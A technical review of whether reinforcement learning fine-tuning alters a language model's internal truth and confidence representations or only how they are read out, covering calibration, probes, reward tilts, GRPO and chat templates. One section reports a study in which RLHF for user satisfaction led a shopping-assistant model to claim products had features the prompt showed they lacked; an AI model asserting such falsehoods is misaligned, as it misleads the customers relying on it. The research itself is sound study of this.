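# Whether Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Changes a Language Model's Internal Uncertainty or Only How It Is Read Out

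## What fine-tuning could change between a hidden state and an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues a text in a way that resembles its training data. Further training on example answers, human preferences or automatically checked rewards turns the base model into a post-trained model, the kind that answers questions in a chat window.

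Base models are often close to well calibrated when they answer questions, meaning that about 70% of the answers they give a 70% probability are correct. Post-trained models mostly do worse. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three open model families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo2) on a set of trivia questions. In every family, the post-trained version was less well calibrated. For Olmo2, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage, every kind of post-training worsened calibration. Part of the difference may come from the chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer coming from the user.

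Fine-tuning could worsen a model's calibration by damaging the internal information that distinguishes true claims from false ones, or reliable answers from guesses. It could also leave that information intact and change only how the network converts it into an answer. In the second case, someone with access to the network could still recover good probabilities from it, perhaps with a very simple correction, but in the first the information needed to do so would be gone. Telling these cases apart requires examining the path from the network's internal state to its output.

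### From hidden state to YES or NO

When a language model receives the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Answer YES or NO.", the network replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms it at each position. Both add their results to the vector already there. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network uses only the hidden state at the final position to choose the next token.

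*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes three operations that turn that vector into probabilities. A final normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and shift to each entry. The unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, then multiplies the result to give each token a score, called its logit. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive probabilities that add up to 1.

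Only two rows of the unembedding matter for a choice between YES and NO. Write h for the normalized final state and u for the YES row minus the NO row. The logit margin is then

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = u · h

and, if the model must pick one of the two words, the softmax reduces to

p(YES) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) = sigmoid(m).

The margin is therefore the log-odds of YES, log(p / (1 − p)). A margin of 0 means a 50% probability of YES, 2 means 88%, and −2 means 12%. If the model always gives its more probable word, it answers YES whenever the margin is positive.

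In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out that the step from h to m reduces a whole vector to one number, and the step from m to the word keeps only that number's sign, so margins of 0.1 and 5 both produce YES. An offset, a constant added to every margin, can therefore change every answer without changing the order of the claims. In an extreme case, a small model they tested answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions, half of them wrongly, while its margins still ranked most valid conclusions above invalid ones.

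The readout includes more than the unembedding matrix, and confidence can change while that matrix stays fixed. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, and Stolfo and colleagues found that roughly a dozen directions in the input space have almost no effect on any logit. Certain neurons in the last layer, which they call entropy neurons, write large vectors into those directions. This increases the standard deviation by which the final normalization divides the hidden state. The rest of the hidden state shrinks, and so do all the logits, which makes the output distribution flatter with little change in which token ranks first.

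To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average while holding the normalization scale fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference to the effect of this replacement for randomly selected neurons, but it removed much of the effect for entropy neurons, in some cases nearly all of it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms the account in models fine-tuned to run without normalization, where the same neurons are still present but removing them barely affects the loss. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model more confident by turning down a handful of neurons, without changing the unembedding.

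### Probes, calibration and discrimination

A researcher who wants to know whether a hidden state separates true claims from false ones can fit a linear probe. The recipe is to collect statements with known truth values, record the hidden state h_ℓ at some layer ℓ for each of them, and use logistic regression to find weights w and a constant b such that

probability of "true" = sigmoid(w · h_ℓ + b)

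matches the labels as well as possible. The vector w is a truth direction. Fitted to labels of whether the model's own answer was right, the same recipe yields a correctness direction.

The probe and the margin are both dot products with a hidden state, but u is part of the network and is used to produce every YES or NO, whereas w comes from the researcher. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can recover the property at that layer, but not whether later layers use it.

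Researchers use the probe in two ways to follow a model through training. They can fit it once and apply it unchanged to later checkpoints, which tests whether the old direction still works, or fit a new one at each checkpoint, which tests whether any direction works. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, call these frozen and refit probes.

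Ravulapalli and Chadha also give a small counterexample to the common inference that the logits must have lost information about the label if a probe of the hidden state is right when the model's answer is wrong. In their example, the label Z is 0 or 1, the hidden state contains Z exactly, and the logits for classes 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is always −2 or −1, so the output is always class 0. The probe gets the label right on every mistake, but Z can also be read off the second logit. The network computes its logits from the final hidden state, so they can never hold more information about the label than that state does, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that they hold less. A probe should therefore be compared with the margin as well as with the answer. Villuri and colleagues diagnose a misplaced threshold when the probe and the margin both rank the claims well but the answers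 are useless. If the probe does well and the margin is at chance, the readout direction misses a verdict that the network has computed.

Discrimination and calibration are different properties of a model's confidence scores. Discrimination is how well the scores rank true claims above false ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn true claim scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores are calibrated if, among all claims given probability q, a fraction q are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size.

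Suppose 70% of a set of claims are true. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to every claim has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't discriminate between true and false claims. If it instead assigns 0.99 to each true claim and 0.98 to each false one, it discriminates perfectly, but its calibration error is almost 0.3. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes AUROC, which measures discrimination, as "indifferent to calibration".

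In practice, too, calibration error can improve while AUROC gets worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a supervised training step meant to improve the confidence that models state. On data unlike the training set, the step cut calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The stated confidence became more accurate on average but somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A change in calibration error, in either direction, is therefore weak evidence about how well a model can still tell them apart.

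### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of example answers. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, shows that this resembles pretraining because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If 70% of the example answers to some kind of question are YES, the loss is lowest when p(YES) is 0.7. Preference training has no such target. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, and the base and SFT versions are better calibrated than the version that also had preference training. The SFT loss doesn't guarantee good calibration, though, since SFT impaired calibration in the Olmo2 models that Tan and colleagues tested.

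Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of paired answers, so that the difference between two answers' rewards predicts which one people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving its probability distribution over answers away from that of a reference model, usually the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model's probabilities.

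In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies the reward, for example by checking the final answer to a math problem. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one question, scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with positive scores more likely.

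All these reward-based methods calculate the reward and the penalty from outputs, without reference to hidden states. Rafailov and colleagues describe separating knowledge from assertion as a goal. They want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold without asserting it in half of its answers. On that view, some gap between internal state and output is a sign that training worked.

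### What a reward does to the log-odds

For one prompt, let π(y) be the new policy's probability of answer y, π_ref(y) the reference policy's, and r(y) the reward. RLHF maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The left-hand sum is the expected reward, and the right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. RLVR with such a penalty has the same objective, as Fan notes, and differs only in where r comes from.

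Fan derives the optimum by adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that does not depend on y into a constant Z, gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z.

The new policy is the reference policy tilted toward reward. For the two answers YES and NO, dividing one equation by the other removes Z, and taking logarithms leaves

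m_new = m_ref + ( r(YES) − r(NO) ) / β.

A reward gap between two answers adds the gap divided by β to their log-odds. If the gap is the same for every claim, the log-odds shift by the same amount for every claim.

Suppose raters like agreeable answers, so YES gets a reward 1 higher than NO for every claim. If β is 0.5, every margin rises by 2. The table compares this change with multiplying every logit by 2.5.

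| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability of YES | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Base log-odds | 0.41 | −0.85 |
| Log-odds after adding 2 | 2.41 | 1.15 |
| Probability after adding 2 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Log-odds after multiplying by 2.5 | 1.01 | −2.12 |
| Probability after multiplying by 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

Adding 2 turns the answer to claim B from NO to YES. Multiplying changes neither answer and pushes both probabilities away from 0.5. If the base probabilities were calibrated, neither new set is. But claim A stays above claim B both times, and the same holds for any number of claims, so AUROC is exactly what it was. One fitted number undoes either change: subtract 2, or divide by 2.5. (Dividing logits is what engineers mean by raising the temperature, and Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired an early RLHF model that way.)

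Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, treat these two changes as rival accounts of what reinforcement learning does. One is the reward tilt. The other is sharpening, which raises the base model's probabilities to a power and renormalizes, and for a one-word answer that is the same as multiplying the logits. (For longer answers, lowering the temperature token by token is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole responses.)

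The result that the tilt leaves the ranking of claims unchanged depends on the reward gap being the same for every claim. If raters reward YES for claim B because they believe it, and are indifferent about claim A, B rises to 0.76 while A stays at 0.60, which reverses their order. If the reward is instead for correct answers, and A is false and B is true, A falls to 0.17 while B rises to 0.76. The model then separates true claims from false ones better than before, at least on the training questions. Reinforcement learning therefore preserves the ranking under some rewards, but not in general.

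Real algorithms also only approximate the formula. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO settles on a two-answer question and found a different curve. With groups of two sampled answers, and YES always earning more, a reference probability p becomes

½ [ 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βp ) ].

At β = 0.5, the two claims end at probabilities of 0.85 and 0.71, keeping their original order. At β = 0.04, the default in one widely used training library, they end at about 0.98 and 0.97. The ranking survives in principle, but the probabilities lose almost all of the difference between a likely and an unlikely claim. Mittal and colleagues observe that many recent training runs drop the penalty. When β is zero, the optimum puts all probability on the answer with the highest reward, and how far the margins move in practice depends on when training stops.

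The tilt has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops this interpretation, treating the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. This evidence is about which answers earn reward. In the example, claim B's probability rose from 0.30 to 0.76 without any new information about the claim itself.

### Three hypotheses

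The formula determines the output but not how the network produces it. To add 2 to every margin, training could alter the unembedding. A change Δu in the readout direction adds Δu · h to each margin, which is nearly constant if Δu points along a component that all final states share. Such a component seems to exist. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) compared the final vectors of different inputs and found average cosine similarities of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where unrelated directions would give about 0. Alternatively, the late layers could add a fixed vector to h, or the middle layers could come to represent claim B as true. Claim B gets 0.76 in all three cases.

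Hypothesis 1 is that fine-tuning changes only the readout, meaning that the probed hidden state keeps its information about truth or reliability and training changes only what happens afterwards. In the literal version, only the unembedding matrix changes. In the functional version, anything after the probed hidden state can change, including later layers, entropy neurons and the final normalization. What counts as readout in the functional version therefore depends on which layer is probed. A change in layer 25 is a readout change for a probe at layer 18, but a representation change for a probe at layer 28.

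A result from Tan and colleagues makes the functional version plausible. They trained a linear map from the final states of a post-trained model to those of its base model, then passed the mapped states through the base model's unembedding. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.04, close to the 0.03 from running the entire base model on the same answers. Much of what the base model's confidence depends on could evidently still be read linearly from the post-trained model's final states. However, the map was trained to match the base model's states, so the experiment does not show that the post-trained model uses this information.

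Hypothesis 2 is that fine-tuning preserves the internal direction but moves claims along it. The vector w still separates true from false in general, but claim B has moved from the "false" side to the "true" side. If every claim shifts by the same amount, the change is an offset inside the network, and AUROC will not detect it. If only the rewarded falsehoods shift, the probe misclassifies those and remains accurate on other claims.

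Hypothesis 3 is that training reorganizes the representation or destroys it. If training reorganizes it, the network still encodes the distinction, but along a different direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports such a change for the distinction between reasoning and factual recall. After GRPO, a probe could still decode the distinction, but the old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a less clear pattern in a model undergoing GRPO on coding tasks. They used probes to read which attribute a prompt had assigned to which item. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refit probe's fell to 0.792, so refitting recovers about half of the drop. They caution that these figures do not divide the change into rotation and loss. Both studies show that reinforcement learning can move a representation, but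 neither examined truth or confidence, so they do not show whether it moves the representation of those.

| | Frozen probe's score for a given claim | Frozen probe's AUROC | Refit probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the readout changes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2. Cases move along the direction | Changes | High, except where the moved cases cross | Same as frozen, unless another direction still separates them |
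| 3a. Representation reorganized | Changes | Falls | Stays high |
| 3b. Representation lost | Changes | Falls | Falls |

AUROC alone cannot distinguish hypothesis 1 from a uniform shift under hypothesis 2. Distinguishing them requires comparing the scores of individual claims with the threshold fitted on the base model. More than one hypothesis can also be true of the same model. For example, training might leave the scores of geography claims unchanged, shift the scores of claims that raters cared about, and reorganize the signal for the model's own reliability.

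## What output probabilities show before and after post-training

Much of the early evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from two documents. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic ran a brief side experiment in a study mostly about base models. Their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options of multiple-choice questions. A helpful and harmless assistant, trained with RLHF from the same series of base models, looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 removed most of the miscalibration, and the same value worked for three different evaluations. The overconfidence didn't surprise the researchers, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever behavior earns the most reward. But they warned that more intensive training might distort calibration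 in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains two calibration plots for the same subset of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The pretrained model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with a calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error is 0.074. The plots don't show whether the model also became worse at ranking right options above wrong ones.

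### Calibration of meanings

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, but a free-form answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording reveals little about the model's confidence in the answer itself. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure confidence by sampling. They put five worked examples in the prompt, draw 50 responses at temperature 1, and group them by answer. For math problems they extract the final answer by pattern matching, and for most other questions a second language model does the grouping. They take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the responses as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 responses name Paris, in whatever wording, the model has answered "Paris" with 70% confidence. A semantically calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence.

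Pretraining never scores a model on this quantity, so it is not obvious why a base model should get it right. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues offer starts from the training loss. Suppose that on some set of questions the model's confidence in its leading answer is c, and that this answer is right a fraction a of the time. Multiply the probability of every response in the leading group by exp(τ) and renormalize. The average log loss then changes by

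log( 1 − c + c · exp(τ) ) − aτ,

which has slope c − a at τ = 0. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, a small negative τ lowers the loss, and the loss is lowest when the confidence has fallen to 0.6. They prove a general version: a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with τ allowed to depend on the confidence, would lower its loss.

The rest of the argument is a conjecture with partial proofs and experimental support. Because pretraining minimizes this loss, it should leave no improvement that the network could easily learn. But the network writes one token at a time. To lower its confidence in "Paris" across all wordings, before the first word it needs a usable estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. It does not need information about whether Paris is correct. To test this, the researchers attached small trainable adapters to Qwen2.5 base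 models and trained them to predict, from a math question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The models that learned this most easily were also the best calibrated. If the account is right, a base model's calibration depends on an internal forecast of its own answer.

Reward-based training doesn't minimize log loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from it, though it doesn't imply that calibration must break.

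More than 650 evaluations mostly fit these predictions. The evaluations covered models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters and used two math and two factual datasets. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and the small ones were as well calibrated as the large ones. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In the Mistral-7B comparison described earlier, the DPO version was trained from the SFT version, so its worse calibration suggests that the preference step was the cause, though this evidence comes from a single lineage.

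Chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, are an exception even without post-training. Base models that reasoned through math problems were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the samples. The theory allows for this because a model can't predict the answer from the question if it still has to work the answer out. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a post-trained model that reasons therefore mixes the effects of post-training and reasoning, which can work in opposite directions.

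### Different ways of asking

Post-trained models also normally answer inside a chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the template from that of the training. They ran six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, testing each instruction-tuned model with and without its template. Training alone raised calibration error by 0.13 on average, and the template added another 0.03. The increase varied widely between models. Training and the template together raised the error from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy rose in every pair.

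They then asked for confidence explicitly, using the probability of the word "true" when the model judged a proposed answer (called P(True)), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". In every pair, the instruction-tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model under all three methods, with or without the template.

In their most informative test, they kept the weights and the question fixed and placed a candidate answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. The instruction-tuned model's average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points when measured by P(True), 18 when the model stated a percentage and 27 when it expressed its confidence in words. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero in the user's turn and as high as 60% in the assistant's. Because the four options of a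 question are mutually exclusive, confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn and between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's. GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, showed the same pattern.

To test the model's "own" answers, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, including options the model would rarely have picked. The effect therefore comes from attributing an answer to the model. It is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would make the model more confident in the user's answers. Some of the overconfidence can't be a permanent loss of information, because moving the same answer to a different turn recovers a better estimate from the same weights. We can't tell from calibration error alone whether the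 assistant's turn only adds a constant to every margin or also changes how the answers rank.

Post-training can affect a model's stated confidence quite differently from its answer probabilities. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned model had a more concentrated answer distribution, stated higher confidence and had worse-calibrated answer probabilities. But its stated confidence was better calibrated in six of the nine.

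| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy, base | ARC-Easy, instruct | MMLU, base | MMLU, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 82.2% | 64.1% | 68.4% |
| Choice entropy (0 = certain, 1 = uniform) | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.457 |
| Average stated confidence | 49.2% | 90.4% | 48.2% | 91.8% |
| Calibration error of answer probabilities | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 33.0 | 8.5 | 16.6 | 23.7 |

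On ARC-Easy, stated confidence rose by 41 points while accuracy did not change and the answer probabilities barely changed. In all four columns, the calibration error of stated confidence is nearly equal to the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Stated confidence was about 50% on both benchmarks for the base model and about 90% for the instruction-tuned model. This rise brought stated confidence closer to accuracy on the easy benchmark and further from it on the hard one. The improved calibration on ARC-Easy is therefore not evidence that the model became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

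This also explains an apparent conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that stated confidence always got worse. They asked about all four options, three of which were wrong, so a general rise in confidence mostly added error. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had selected, which was right more often than not. Whether post-training appears to improve stated confidence therefore depends partly on which answers a researcher asks about.

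### What a successful repair implies

Fitting a single temperature still corrects much of the overconfidence in current models. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested general-purpose models as content moderators, the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. Fitting it cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any moderation decision or the ranking of items by confidence.

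For a choice between two answers, this is guaranteed, as in the earlier worked example. With more options it is only partly true. Temperature preserves the order of the options within a question, but it can change which of two questions has the higher top probability. For example, if one question's options have probabilities 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another's have 0.45, 0.183, 0.183 and 0.183, the first question has the higher top probability. Halving the temperature changes the top probabilities to 0.52 and 0.67, so the second question's is now higher. Pure sharpening can therefore shift AUROC somewhat on a multiple-choice test, even though applying the inverse temperature would restore every probability exactly.

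A successful repair shows that the trained model's ranking of answers was compatible with good calibration, but the ranking could still be poor. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model trained by RLVR stated its confidence on medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which squeezed stated values between 0.5 and 1.0 into a band from 0.50 to 0.62. Even perfectly calibrated scores can't have an AUROC above about 0.56 if they all lie in that band. But calibrated scores that range widely between 0 and 1 must separate true claims from false ones well, since claims scored 0.9 are true far more often than those scored 0.2. To show that training preserved the base model's ranking, a researcher needs repaired probabilities that are still well spread out or, more directly, an AUROC as high as the base model's on the same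 questions.

When temperature scaling fails to correct overconfidence, the cause is also unclear. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), it only partly corrected the overconfidence of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B on out-of-distribution questions, and the model's most confident answers were still right less often than their probabilities implied. Training may have inflated confidence more on some questions than on others, or the new questions may have needed a different temperature from the one fitted. Temperature scaling would also fail if training had added the same offset to every margin, even though this would leave the ranking intact. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature can only flatten or sharpen the preferences a model already has. If training has added 2 to every margin between YES and NO, dividing the margins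 by a temperature won't turn a wrong YES back into a NO, but subtracting 2 will. A fair test of whether one simple correction is enough should therefore fit both a scale and an offset.

Neither outcome shows where in the network the change occurred. Even if the repair fails, training may have left the hidden state unchanged while making the readout discard its finer distinctions.

### When the output loses the ranking

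Reinforcement learning can also remove those distinctions from the output, so that no correction can restore them. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast events that are partly random. The model outputs a probability q, and the reward is the log-likelihood of the outcome, which is log q if the event occurs and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected reward is highest when q equals the true probability p, so the reward favors calibrated forecasts.

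Their first experiment used a toy model with 20 categories of question, each with its own hidden probability, and 99 possible forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99. GRPO pushed the forecast to 0.99 for every category whose hidden probability was above one half, and to 0.01 for every category below one half. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, learned nearly perfect forecasts from the same reward. GRPO did too once the researchers removed its division by the group's standard deviation.

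Their approximate formula for the GRPO update explains the collapse. Without the division, raising a forecast slightly changes the expected reward at a rate of

p / q − (1 − p) / (1 − q),

which is zero when q = p. Now suppose that the forecasts in a group cluster tightly around q. The spread of their rewards is proportional to 1/q if the event occurs and to 1/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread cancels both factors and leaves

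p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The direction of the push no longer depends on the forecast q. If p is 0.6, the push is upward whether q is 0.6, 0.8 or 0.95, and it stops only at the highest forecast available. An overconfident forecast should receive a large penalty when the event does not occur, but the normalization shrinks that penalty.

In the toy experiment, GRPO ended with a calibration error of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.75, compared with less than 0.01 and 0.82 for the other methods. These figures are about what we would expect from the collapse. If the hidden probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts have an AUROC of 0.83, and forecasts that show only which side of one half a category falls on have an AUROC of 0.75. All methods had the same accuracy, because accuracy depends only on getting that side right. Adjusting the outputs with a temperature or offset cannot separate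 a category with a hidden probability of 0.55 from one at 0.95 once both receive a forecast of 0.99.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on results from a gene-editing screen. The model forecast whether disabling a given gene would strongly affect a given property of the cell. With GRPO, the calibration error was 0.29 and the AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.04 or less and 0.72 for the alternatives. The data were balanced and the model was about 67% accurate, so yes-or-no answers alone would have given an AUROC of about 0.67. The forecasts therefore kept some of the finer ranking, but perhaps less than half.

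These experiments count against the general claim that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident, since it produced well-calibrated forecasts with a suitable reward and an unbiased update. They also show that a common algorithm can damage the ranking in the output, which we would not expect from the simple reward-tilt calculation. But Bereket and Leskovec measured only what Qwen3-4B wrote. Its hidden states may still have differed between the 55% and 95% cases when it gave both an extreme forecast.

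### An index of indifference to truth

One study appears to go further and compare what a model asserts with what it internally believes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − | r(p, y) |,

where y is 1 if the model claims that a statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite, p is the model's "internal belief" that the statement is true, and r is the correlation between them. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely (or systematically invert them, as a consistent liar's would). An index near 1 means that they are unrelated.

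In the experiments, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B acted as shopping assistants. The prompt listed each product's features, and a customer asked for a particular feature. The researchers compared each model with a version that had undergone RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. For Llama 3 8B, this training raised the rate of positive claims about the feature from 12% to 68% when the prompt showed that the product lacked it, and from 21% to 85% when the prompt didn't specify it. The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

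That is close to the hypothesis that only the readout changes, but p, the "internal belief", is itself an output probability, not a measurement of the network's internal state. The researchers asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature, and took the probability of the first token of its answer. This probability is computed through the same unembedding as the claim, so the index compares two outputs of one network, one given in reply to a direct question and the other in a sales conversation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture the model's uncertainty. Any relevant facts were also in the prompt, so the test concerns information the model had just read, not knowledge stored in its weights.

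The index can also rise without the link between p and the claims weakening. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model claims a feature whenever p exceeds 0.5, the correlation is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, p still determines every claim, but the correlation falls to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48. An offset in favor of positive claims can therefore, on its own, produce an increase as large as the reported one.

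An offset seems to account for much of the change in claim rates. RLHF raised the rate at which Llama 3 8B made a positive claim from 87.5% to 97.8% when the product had the feature, from 20.9% to 84.5% when this was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked it. In log-odds, these increases are 1.8, 3.0 and 2.8. A uniform offset would have raised all three equally, but the gap between the first and last cases shrank from 4.0 to 3.0. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over many conversations, but the result is what one would expect from a large push toward YES combined with a smaller loss of discrimination in what the assistant told customers.

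## Truth probes carried from base models to post-trained models

Output probabilities can't show whether training changed a model's internal states or only what the later layers do with them. A more direct test is to fit a truth probe on the base model's hidden states and apply it, without refitting, to those of a model post-trained from it. The probe can be reused because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and keeps its architecture, so the two models' hidden states have the same length and each entry starts out with the same role.

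To interpret the frozen probe's accuracy on the post-trained model, researchers need to compare it with the same probe's accuracy on the base model and with the accuracy of a probe refitted to the post-trained model.

Probe accuracy can't show that the post-trained model uses the information. A causal version of the test checks this by adding the base model's truth direction to the post-trained model's hidden state while the model judges a statement. If the addition changes the model's answer from FALSE to TRUE, the post-trained model's later layers still respond to that direction.

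### The same direction before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran both tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each family, they compared the base model with the developer's instruct model, which has gone through every stage of post-training, and with a version of the base model given only SFT, on a public collection of example answers called Tulu. Many of the test statements come from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) and are short and unambiguous, such as "The otter is a mammal." Marks and Tegmark found evidence that large enough models represent the truth of such statements linearly.

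The truth direction is a difference between two averages:

t = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, taken from layer 12 of Llama's 32 layers and layer 13 of Mistral's. The probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as sigmoid(h · t), so it classifies the statement as true when h · t is positive. Du and colleagues fitted each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. This guards against a problem identified in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), that earlier truth probes were trained on one or a few datasets and may have fitted incidental features of that data.

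The table gives the percentage of statements that each probe classified correctly in the Llama models.

| Test statements | Base probe on base | SFT model's own probe | Base probe on SFT | Instruct model's own probe | Base probe on instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.06 | 84.50 | 85.32 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.16 | 98.45 | 98.88 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
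| Inventors' home countries | 92.72 | 91.96 | 93.12 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 96.01 | 95.64 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 94.87 | 97.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 77.58 | 77.72 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

The base probe scored within 4 points of the instruct model's own probe on all six sets and beat it on three. In Mistral's instruct model, the base probe did between 0.2 points worse and 4.7 points better than the model's own probe. The base probe can do better, even without retraining, because neither probe was trained on the test topic. The instruct model's own probe is therefore a fair comparison but not an upper limit.

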